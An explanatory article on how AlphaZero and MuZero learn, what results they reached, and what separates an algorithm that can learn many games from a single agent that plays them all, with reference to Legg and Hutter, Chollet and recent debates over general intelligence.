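# Algorithmic generality and single-agent generality in AlphaZero and MuZero

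## AlphaZero and MuZero: what they are and how they learn

In December 2017, DeepMind, an artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, introduced AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. A single training algorithm, the procedure that turns experience of a game into a finished player, produced all three results. MuZero followed in 2019 and matched AlphaZero at the three board games without a copy of the rules to plan with. It also set new records on a standard collection of 57 Atari 2600 video games.

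DeepMind ran the algorithm afresh for each game and got a separate network each time. The network that plays chess cannot play Go, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi does not play Go well either. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called the mastery of three games an important step toward systems that generalise. To judge how general the programs are, one has to know how they learn and what carries over from one game to the next.

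### Networks, self-play and search

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program acts, eventually receives a reward, and changes so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. In chess the reward comes only when the game ends, and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A player may have made forty moves by then, and the result doesn't show which of them were good. Much of the machinery described below exists to deal with this problem.

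The part of the program that changes during training is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns one set of numbers into another. Its millions of parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the chain that determine the output for a given input. If the parameters are random, the output is noise. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering it would reduce the network's error, then adjusts it slightly in that direction.

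AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and gives two outputs. The policy output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value output is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game for the player whose turn it is. If White is to move and can safely take Black's queen, a well-trained network puts most of the probability on the capture and returns a value close to +1.

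The training data comes from self-play games, in which the program plays both sides. Self-play requires no human games and keeps the opponent at a useful level. Both sides play randomly at first, and as the network improves, so does its opponent.

The network alone does not pick the move. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and spends most of its effort on those the network rates well. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the October 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero (AlphaZero's direct predecessor), give the procedure in detail. For every move *a* from a position *s*, the search tree stores three numbers: *P*, the probability the policy gave the move; *N*, the number of simulations that have tried it; and *Q*, the average value of the positions those simulations reached.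 Each new simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest *Q* + *U*, where

U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all moves *b* available in the position, and the constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search then adds the position to the tree and includes its value in the average for each move that led there.

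Suppose, for example, that the search has run 100 simulations and c_puct is 1. Move A has a prior probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.1, only 5 visits and an average value of 0.20. For A, *U* is 0.5 × 10 / 81, or about 0.06; for B, it is 0.1 × 10 / 6, or about 0.17. Adding the average values gives totals of about 0.16 for A and 0.37 for B, so the next simulation tries B. The search will visit B more often if its average value holds up, but will gradually return to A if that value drops sharply.

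At the end of the search, the program converts the number of times it visited each move from the current position into a new set of probabilities, written **π**. These are usually much better than the network's first guess. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues measured the gap on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network scored 3,055 when it played its top-rated move without any search, and 5,185 with search. The agent that plays is therefore the trained network and the search together.

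### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind built four programs in this line, each needing less prior knowledge than the one before. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), which announced the fourth, charts the progression from AlphaGo, which started with human games, knowledge specific to Go, and the rules, to MuZero, which started with none of the three.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which preceded AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaGo had a policy network and a value network, trained on human expert games and then on self-play. It judged positions using both the value network and rollouts, in which a cruder policy quickly plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

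AlphaGo Zero, introduced in October 2017, did without the human games AlphaGo had learned from and trained only on self-play, starting from random play. It also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, dropped the rollouts, and took only the stones on the board as input, where AlphaGo had used some hand-engineered features. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited these simplifications with making the system stronger and more general. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

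AlphaGo Zero relied on two features of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its meaning, so the program turned each training position into eight. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. Neither holds for chess, where pawns move in only one direction and draws are common. AlphaZero therefore dropped the symmetry trick and estimated the expected result, including draws, instead of the probability of winning. AlphaZero also keeps a single network and updates it continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate games only after it had won 55% of its games against the previous best.

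The changes seem small compared with the removal of human games, but they allowed the method to be applied to chess and shogi. For decades the strongest chess programs had used a different approach. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, scored positions using features that strong players and programmers had designed by hand, such as king safety and pawn structure, and searched with many rules of thumb specific to chess. People had to redo much of that work to adapt such a program to another game.

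AlphaZero kept the rules of each game and used them in its search to compute the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game is over. MuZero replaced all three uses of the rules with predictions from a network.

### One cycle of AlphaZero's training

Training begins with random parameters θ. The program plays a game against itself, running a search of 800 simulations at each turn to obtain move probabilities **π**. It picks each move at random in proportion to these probabilities, so that its games vary. Random noise added to the policy at the root of the search lets it try unlikely moves too. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, labelled with the search probabilities **π** for that position and the result *z* from the point of view of the player to move.

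Meanwhile a second set of machines draws batches of 4,096 positions from recent games and adjusts the parameters. The network looks at a position *s* and returns its policy **p** and its value *v*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, define the error to reduce, called the loss, as

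l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the game's outcome and the value the network predicted. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, which counts as 1, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it had given the position 0.9, the term would be 0.01.

The second term compares the network's policy with the search probabilities. The dot means multiplying the search probability of each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, then adding up the products. Suppose there are two moves, and the search gave them probabilities of 75% and 25%. A network that rated them equally incurs a penalty of about 0.69, while one that matched the search incurs about 0.56, the lowest possible for that search result. Training on this term therefore moves the network's policy toward the search probabilities.

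The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant *c*. It discourages large parameters, which tend to occur in networks that have memorised their examples and do badly on new ones.

The next games use the updated parameters, and the cycle repeats. This loop gets around the problem of having only a single reward at the end of the game. The result *z* gives little information about any one move, but the search provides a detailed target for every position, better than the network could have produced alone. Once the network has learned to match that target, it produces in one evaluation roughly what used to take 800 simulations, and the next search starts from this improved output. In chess, according to the preprint, training ran for 700,000 batches and 44 million games. It took nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips playing the games.

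### How MuZero plans without the rules

A chess program can look ahead because it can compute exactly what the board will look like after a move. Outside board games such a perfect simulator is often missing. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had MuZero learn a substitute. It consists of three functions, all of them neural networks, which train together:

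- The representation function *h* takes recent observations, such as the last 32 screen images of an Atari game, and condenses them into a block of numbers called the hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
- The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real board: **p**^k, v^k = f(s^k).

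The index *k* counts imagined steps into the future. Training only requires a hidden state to support good predictions of reward, policy and value. The state does not have to resemble the board or the screen, or hold enough information to reconstruct the picture, so it can omit details of the scenery that never affect the score.

The search then runs much as in AlphaZero. MuZero applies *h* once to the current situation to produce the hidden state at the root of the tree. Each simulation moves down the tree by balancing value and exploration as described above. At the edge of the tree, it uses *g* to predict the result of one more action and *f* to evaluate that result, then passes the value back up together with any rewards predicted on the way. Atari scores have no fixed range, so the program rescales values using the highest and lowest found so far in the current tree. Schrittwieser and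 colleagues could instead have entered a maximum score by hand for each game, but they avoided this because it would have been prior knowledge about the game.

"Without the rules" needs a small qualification. The real game is still played by its rules, and MuZero is given the list of legal moves for the current position on the board. It has no such list for positions deeper in the search tree, so the search could in principle include an illegal move there. In practice, the network soon learns to give such moves almost no probability, because they never occur in the games it trains on.

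To train the three functions, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, starts at some moment *t*, and runs the model forward for five steps along the actions that really followed. At each step it compares three predictions with the record:

l_t(θ) = Σ_k [ l^r(u_(t+k), r^k) + l^v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l^p(**π**_(t+k), **p**^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here *u* is the reward the game actually gave, and l^r, l^v and l^p measure the errors in reward, value and policy. The targets **π** and *z* have the same roles as before, except that in Atari, where a game can last half an hour, *z* is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that.

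MuZero's learned simulator works very well in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about a tenth of a second of search per move and then let it search for up to ten seconds, and it still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. Search helped much less in Atari. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy directly. They suspect that the learned model is less accurate in Atari. Whatever the reason, by the end of training most of MuZero's skill at an Atari game comes from the parameters it learned for that game, not from search.

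### The match and Atari results

People often confuse two sets of AlphaZero results. The first is in the 2017 preprint. The second, from longer matches under different conditions, is in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2018. The opponents were Stockfish in chess, the 2017 computer champion Elmo in shogi, and AlphaGo Zero in Go.

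| | Silver and colleagues, 2017 preprint | Silver and colleagues, 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Chess | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won |
| Go | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% of games won |
| Training time: chess, shogi, Go | 9 hours, 12 hours, 34 hours | 9 hours, 12 hours, 13 days |

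Further matches in the *Science* version support the chess result, despite its many draws. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves, and it won matches starting from each of the most common human openings. It still won with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but they ran on different kinds of hardware, so their computing power can't be compared exactly.

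The 61% figure for Go comes from a match against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps, the same number as AlphaZero. AlphaZero did not play DeepMind's strongest AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 3.1 million steps over 40 days. The result still shows that AlphaZero lost no strength by giving up the symmetry trick when both programs trained for the same number of steps.

MuZero equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. For Atari, the usual yardstick is the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%:

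(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In River Raid, a shooting game, random play earns about 1,339 points, the human tester earned 17,118 and MuZero earned 323,417. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%, MuZero's score is 2,041%, which is also its median across the 57 games. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

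MuZero's median human-normalized score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, but it did very poorly in a few of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must carry out a long series of correct actions before earning any points, MuZero scored zero and the human tester scored 4,753. It also scored close to zero in Venture and Pitfall, and did worse than random play in Skiing. MuZero learned each game in a separate training run, so the median doesn't measure how well a single trained agent can play many different games.

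## Two meanings of a general AI system

MuZero trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games, which is good evidence that the algorithm is general but no evidence that any single agent is. Because "general" can describe both an algorithm and an agent it trains, it is easy to mistake evidence of one kind of generality for evidence of the other.

### The order of "every" and "some"

Let T be a set of tasks. For each task t in T, fix a passing score θ_t, such as the level of a strong human player, and write V(a, t) for the average score of agent a at that task. A training algorithm has algorithmic generality over T when

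for every task t in T, a training run on t yields some agent a with V(a, t) ≥ θ_t.

Single-agent generality over T asks for something else:

there is some agent a, with one set of parameters, such that V(a, t) ≥ θ_t for every task t in T.

The two statements use nearly the same words in a different order. If "for every task" comes first, the agent may change with the task, but if "some agent" comes first, the same agent must handle every task. The first doesn't imply the second, just as everyone having a mother doesn't imply that one woman is everyone's mother.

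Some invented scores make the difference visible. The pass mark is 0.8.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on chess | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent trained on shogi | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Agent trained on Go | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Agent trained on all three | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Algorithmic generality requires at least one passing score in every column, which the three specialists provide. Single-agent generality requires one row with passing scores in every column. Without the bottom row, the table would still show algorithmic generality but not single-agent generality. This is AlphaZero's situation, so algorithmic generality does not entail single-agent generality.

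Single-agent generality also does not imply algorithmic generality, at least for a given training algorithm. A method might produce a good agent by training on fifty games together but fail when training on one of them alone, because rewards in that game are too rare to learn from without skills learned in the others.

Algorithmic generality and single-agent generality both depend on which tasks are listed and the score required to pass each one. The two properties coincide if the list contains only chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that even a very simple system achieves its goals in some environments, and that no finite system achieves every goal in every environment. They conclude that generality is a matter of degree along many dimensions. A claim that a system is general is therefore incomplete unless it specifies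 the tasks.

### The cost of the next task

Neither definition mentions experience. An algorithm that needs 44 million games to master chess and one that needs 400 count alike. So a third quantity matters: what the next task costs, given the tasks already learned. Write C(t | S) for the experience a learner needs to reach the pass mark on task t after training on the tasks in S, and C(t | ∅) for what it needs from scratch. The transfer ratio is

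ρ(t | S) = C(t | S) / C(t | ∅)

A ratio below 1 means earlier training helped, and a ratio above 1 means it hindered, which researchers call negative transfer.

Suppose a program starting from random parameters needs 8 million games to pass at chess and 10 million to pass at Go. Starting from its chess parameters, it needs only 4 million to pass at Go. The ratio of Go games needed with chess training to those needed without it is 0.4, and learning both chess and Go takes 12 million games instead of 18 million. Someone who wanted only a Go player would still do better to skip chess, since 12 million is more than 10 million. If the program had needed 13 million games of Go after chess, the ratio would have been 1.3.

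AlphaZero starts each run from random parameters, so its ratio is 1 however much two games have in common. If 57 games each took the same amount of training from scratch, and each game after the first had a ratio of 0.5, the whole set would take as much training as 29 separate runs instead of 57.

The ratio depends on the pass mark, because a chess-trained program might reach beginner level at Go sooner without reaching master level sooner. It can also depend on whether the program learns chess or Go first. If earlier training raises the final level of play without speeding up learning, the ratio won't show it. Detecting that effect requires comparing scores after equal experience.

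### What generality is not

Transfer measures how much practice earlier learning saves, and a learner can have it without breadth. If the program above loses its chess ability while learning Go, its ratio is still 0.4, but it never plays both games well at the same time. A different program might pass at both games after 18 million games of practice, without transfer saving it any.

Joint training is the most obvious route to single-agent generality, but it doesn't guarantee it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) describes how joint training can help or hurt performance. Tasks with shared structure can help each other. Other tasks compete for the network's capacity or push the same parameters in opposite directions, and the joint network ends up worse than a specialist.

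An agent that learns tasks in sequence must also retain what it learned earlier, so its chess score must still be above the pass mark after it learns Go. It can meet this condition with a ratio of exactly 1, without forgetting or gaining anything.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses earlier tasks to improve the learning procedure itself, so that it works better on tasks the learner has not yet met. For instance, it can find starting parameters that need only a little further training on a new task. Knowing what a bishop is worth helps with variants of chess, while a habit of testing unfamiliar moves early helps with almost any game. The sign of meta-learning is that the ratio for new tasks keeps falling as the number of earlier tasks grows.

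### Where one agent ends

A single program could contain AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go networks, plus a few lines of code that identify the game from the board and load the right network. By the definition above, this program has single-agent generality over the three games, because it has one large set of parameters and passes in all three. The same method works for any finite list of tasks that an algorithm can learn, as long as the program can identify which task it has been given.

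Using a program that loads a separately trained network for each of three games feels like cheating. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, discuss a similar complaint from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes for human by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They answer that they don't care how a system works inside if it succeeds across a huge range of problems. Yet they also object to intelligence tests because a collection of specialised algorithms could earn a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. The two positions are consistent because the range of tasks differs. The switching program is as good as any other system at its three games, but it has no network for draughts and would need a full training run to play it. This weakness is measured by the training needed for a new game, not by scores on the original three.

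Suppose an agent meets an unfamiliar game, rents some computers, runs AlphaZero's algorithm on the game, and plays with the resulting network. DeepMind's later theorem prover AlphaProof does something like this when it trains on variants of a single hard problem. If the training code and rented computers count as part of the agent, then one agent can eventually play every game the algorithm can learn, so algorithmic generality gives it single-agent generality. The agent lacks single-agent generality if it consists only of the network it had when the game began.

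In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) draws a related distinction between a system's ability to handle situations it has not met before and its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has met. He notes that the two become equivalent if the developer counts as part of the system. AlphaZero and DeepMind's engineers together formed a very general agent in 2017, but the engineers were already very general without AlphaZero.

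Time matters as much as the boundary. Legg and Hutter ask whether an agent must be able to do a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. An agent that has to move within a minute cannot wait hours for AlphaZero's algorithm to finish a training run. A claim of single-agent generality therefore needs to specify how much time or experience the agent has to reach the pass mark.

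Some networks learn without changing any parameters. They keep a memory of what has happened so far in an episode, and the memory changes what they do next, as in some of the agents DeepMind built after MuZero. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is a fixed rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and returns the next action. One of their examples keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and experiments the rest of the time. This agent learns even though its rule never changes. Counting parameter updates would imply that such an agent needs no learning for a new task, so one has to count the tries it needs within the episode instead. The training that gave it this ability belongs in S, among the tasks already learned.

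A person who learns chess at ten and Go at thirty uses the same brain for both games, can still play chess, and probably learned Go more easily because of the practice in reading ahead. In people the learner and the player are the same individual, so ordinary speech has little need for separate words for them. Chollet traces to this the common mistake of inferring that a machine has general ability because it plays chess well. The inference works for people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to acquire skills. It fails for machines because a machine may have reached the same level in another way.

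The person also needs far less training, at least as measured in games. Ten games a day for fifty years comes to about 180,000, less than half a percent of AlphaZero's 44 million. But this comparison overstates the person's advantage, because the person never started from nothing. Chollet lists assumptions that humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and space. S is therefore never empty for a human, and nobody can measure how many games a human would need to learn chess from scratch.

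### Rating the agent

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence rates agents. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter began from the informal idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in many kinds of environment, and turned it into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ_(μ∈E) 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that returns observations and rewards in response to actions. E contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V_μ^π is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment for about a millionth. The weight depends on complexity rather than difficulty, and a complex environment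 can be easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

This is single-agent generality with the pass marks removed and "for every task" replaced by a weighted average. With equal weights on the three games in the table above, each specialist averages 0.35 and the joint agent 0.83, although each specialist beats the joint agent at one game. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It does very well in one environment of small weight and badly in the rest, so it ranks below the simple table-keeping learner. AlphaZero's chess network alone would do no better. The weighted sum is also higher for an agent that learns new environments quickly, because it collects more of their reward.

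No one can compute the sum, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the definition's major downside is that it cannot evaluate real agents directly, and offers a workable substitute. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) raises the objection that the weights are very high for the simplest problems, so skill at something as complicated as chess barely affects the sum.

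The rankings also depend on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to write the shortest descriptions. A language with chess built in as a short command would give chess a large weight and raise Deep Blue's ranking. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can shift in this way but expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple reference machines. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more broadly that for every formula that reduces general intelligence to a number, another about equally plausible formula gives a very different number.

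### Rating the learner

By contrast, Chollet, then a researcher at Google, calls an algorithm that builds and trains networks for games an "intelligent system" and the finished network for one game a "skill program". In his account, only the algorithm could be intelligent, and the network is a product of any intelligence the algorithm has.

He defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Stripped of its details, his formula averages the following over a chosen range of tasks:

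value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how much good play in new situations differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been enough in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the learner started with. Experience is the relevant information it took in while learning, so repeated games from which it learns nothing don't count. Two algorithms that reach the same level at Go score differently if one needed far more experience.

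So Chollet's measure is a graded form of algorithmic generality with the cost built in. It leaves transfer out, at least in its basic version, which wipes the learner's memory before each new task and so fixes the transfer ratio at 1. He says the set-up extends readily to lifelong learning. He also defines the generalisation difficulty from one task to another:

H(Sol₂ | Sol₁) / H(Sol₂)

H(Sol₂) is the length of the shortest program that solves the new task, and H(Sol₂ | Sol₁) is the length of what must be added when the solution to the old task is already given. A value near 0 means that the old solution contains nearly everything the new one needs. This measure resembles the transfer ratio, but it counts bits of program rather than experience, so the two can disagree. For example, a good Go program might need only a short edit to play chess well, even if no known training method could find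 that edit.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, is unconvinced by the mathematics. Program lengths in two languages can differ by a constant, which is usually harmless, but here the constant is added to both the numerator and the denominator of a ratio. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 100, a ratio of 1/100. In a language that adds a million to both, the ratio is almost 1, so a task that was rated among the easiest is now rated among the hardest. The lengths are also uncomputable. Gurevich still likes the informal idea and doesn't think it needs this foundation. That seems right. The transfer ratio doesn't need it either, because one measures it by running the training twice.

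Chollet argues that with unlimited training data, even a look-up table that matches each situation to the most similar one on record could master any video game, so high skill gained from unlimited data is no sign of intelligence. This criticism applies directly to game-playing programs that train by self-play, which can generate endless data. The comparison with a table goes too far, since chess has vastly more positions than any table could hold, and a network has to generalise within the game to play it well. But Chollet calls generalisation within one game "local", and it is little evidence of how much training the next game will need.

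### Learning a task and doing it

In February 2026, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv sorted competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) along two axes. The first is whether the AI can learn to do tasks or can already do them; the researcher Eric Drexler had also distinguished learning from competence. The second is which tasks the definition covers: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

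The learning side of Goldfeder and colleagues' map roughly matches algorithmic generality, and the doing side roughly matches single-agent generality. The match is only rough because "can learn" covers both a method that starts afresh every time and an agent that keeps and builds on what it has learned. Some placements are also debatable. For example, Goldfeder and colleagues say that Legg and Hutter put ability above adaptability, but Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as adapting and learning as fast as the problem allows, and their measure of intelligence counts the reward an agent earns while it learns.

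The four reject every definition of AGI they examine as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They don't define "useful". They measure this intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills.

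Learning speed is a useful measure, but it depends on the unit. AlphaZero learned very quickly in clock time but needed an extraordinarily large number of games. Speed on a single new task also can't show whether a system draws on its earlier training. Testing that requires a comparison with the same system trained on the task from scratch.

They draw on biology, economics and engineering to argue for specialisation. Organisms that do better in one niche often do worse in another, and competition drives out firms that fail to meet their market's demands. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. They say that different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry folding.

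They allow that, as an exception, a system that does both jobs might match the specialists if it recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing each task to its own part of the network. This is a large concession, because such a system is still one agent, somewhere between the switching program and a fully shared network. The argument also concerns which system does best, while single-agent generality requires only that the agent pass. In the invented table, the joint agent does worse than a specialist at every game but still passes all of them.

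### What "no free lunch" rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues rely heavily on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, any two optimisation algorithms have the same average performance across all possible problems when every problem counts equally.

The same thing happens with prediction. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit row, where each digit is 0 or 1, and must guess the third. There are eight possible rows. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for four of them, and so is the rule "switch to the other digit". If all eight rows are equally likely, no rule can beat a coin toss. If the constant rows, 000 and 111, are each twice as likely as each of the others, repeating is right 60% of the time and switching 40%. A learner can do better than chance only if some problems are more likely than others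 and its rule works well on the more likely ones.

The theorem depends on counting all problems equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and they replied to an earlier critic that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to their definition. Chollet, who thinks human intelligence is quite specialised, grants that the problems our universe poses are not spread evenly over all conceivable ones. The theorem shows that a learner must make assumptions, but not that they must be narrow. It applies to learning methods as well as finished agents, so it gives no reason to prefer AI that learns tasks to AI that can already do them. If the authors' own target escapes the theorem, that is because they limit the target to useful tasks.

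They have a separate argument that needs no theorem. An agent with finite energy to spend on infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none for each. This assumes that every task draws on its own share of the budget. If each new task cost half as much as the one before, infinitely many tasks would cost only twice as much as the first:

C + C/2 + C/4 + … = 2C

Savings like that are unlikely across all computable tasks, since most of them are unrelated. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no agent will do everything. For a finite set of related tasks, whether it is practical for one agent to learn them all depends on the transfer ratio, which has to be measured experimentally.

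### Are brains general learners?

The paper followed a public quarrel. In December 2025 LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he offered chess as proof, saying that people are terrible at it compared with machines because they lack the memory to search a large tree of moves.

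Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded the point behind "no free lunch", that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that a general system has an architecture that can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

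Goldfeder and colleagues answered that, even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt, a brain with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Chollet gives an example of how specialised people are. They are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

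Hassabis's claim and his critics' claims are largely compatible. His is a claim of algorithmic generality, that for every computable task, the learner can succeed given enough time, memory and data. His critics fix those amounts at what a person actually has, then count the tasks at which the learner can succeed.

However, the appeal to Turing machines only concerns what a system can compute once it has the right program, not whether it will find that program by learning. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, but it doesn't learn on its own.

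A simpler case for human generality doesn't need the theory. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the view that humans are paradigm examples of general intelligence, that a pocket calculator plainly isn't one, and that we can recognise clear cases by their behaviour without exact boundaries. People's behaviour shows both breadth and the capacity to keep learning, but a machine can have one without the other. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, praised the growing generality of their reasoning but said that they still couldn't learn from experience.

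## What AlphaZero and MuZero keep from game to game, and what they learn anew

"We trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game," Silver and colleagues wrote in the 2017 preprint. DeepMind's engineers reused the code and nearly all the settings across games, but each network started from random parameters, so the shogi program gained nothing from the chess program's training.

### The parts that stayed the same

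The search, the loss and the body of the network (the layers between its input and output) were identical in all three games. Each run also followed the same schedule. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples moves the parameters, began at 0.2 and fell in three stages to 0.0002.

DeepMind had tuned the search settings of AlphaGo Zero with an automatic optimiser. AlphaZero mostly inherited its settings from that program and used them for every game. They also worked for chess and shogi, which is good evidence of algorithmic generality because these two games suit the design less well. The network's layers slide small filters across the board, applying the same weights at every point. This fits Go, whose rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend mostly on neighbouring stones. It fits chess less well because a pawn has special moves on certain ranks and a queen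 can cross the whole board in one turn.

Silver and colleagues changed one search setting between games, the random noise that makes the search try unlikely moves. They set its parameter α in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves: 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. A small α concentrates the noise on a few moves, chosen at random each time. At the chess value, the noise in Go would spread over many more moves and affect each one only slightly.

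People also had to supply some knowledge of each game. They wrote the rules into the search, designed a way to present the board and the moves to the network, and set a maximum game length, after which chess and shogi games counted as draws. Someone who wanted AlphaZero to learn draughts would have to do all this again, though it would be far less work than writing a draughts program with hand-made strategy.

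### Why the chess network can't play shogi

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of planes, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In chess, one plane has a 1 wherever the player has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else, and another does the same for knights. Six kinds of piece for each side make 12 planes, and two more record whether the position has occurred before. The input covers the last eight positions, which makes 8 × 14 = 112 planes. Seven more planes give the player's colour, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress, for a total of 119.

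Shogi needs more planes because it has more kinds of piece and players can return captured pieces to the board. Go needs only 17. Each of the last eight positions takes two planes, one for each player's stones, and the remaining plane gives the colour of the player to move.

The network's outputs also differ between games. For chess, it gives 4,672 probabilities, one for each of 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares. Fifty-six of the 73 are moves in a straight line (eight directions and up to seven squares), eight are knight moves, and nine are pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. Most of the 4,672 moves are illegal in any given position, and the program sets the probabilities of the illegal ones to zero. For Go, a move is either a point on the board or a pass.

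| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input array | 8 × 8 × 119 | 9 × 9 × 362 | 19 × 19 × 17 |
| Numbers in the input | 7,616 | 29,322 | 6,137 |
| Moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration noise, α | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

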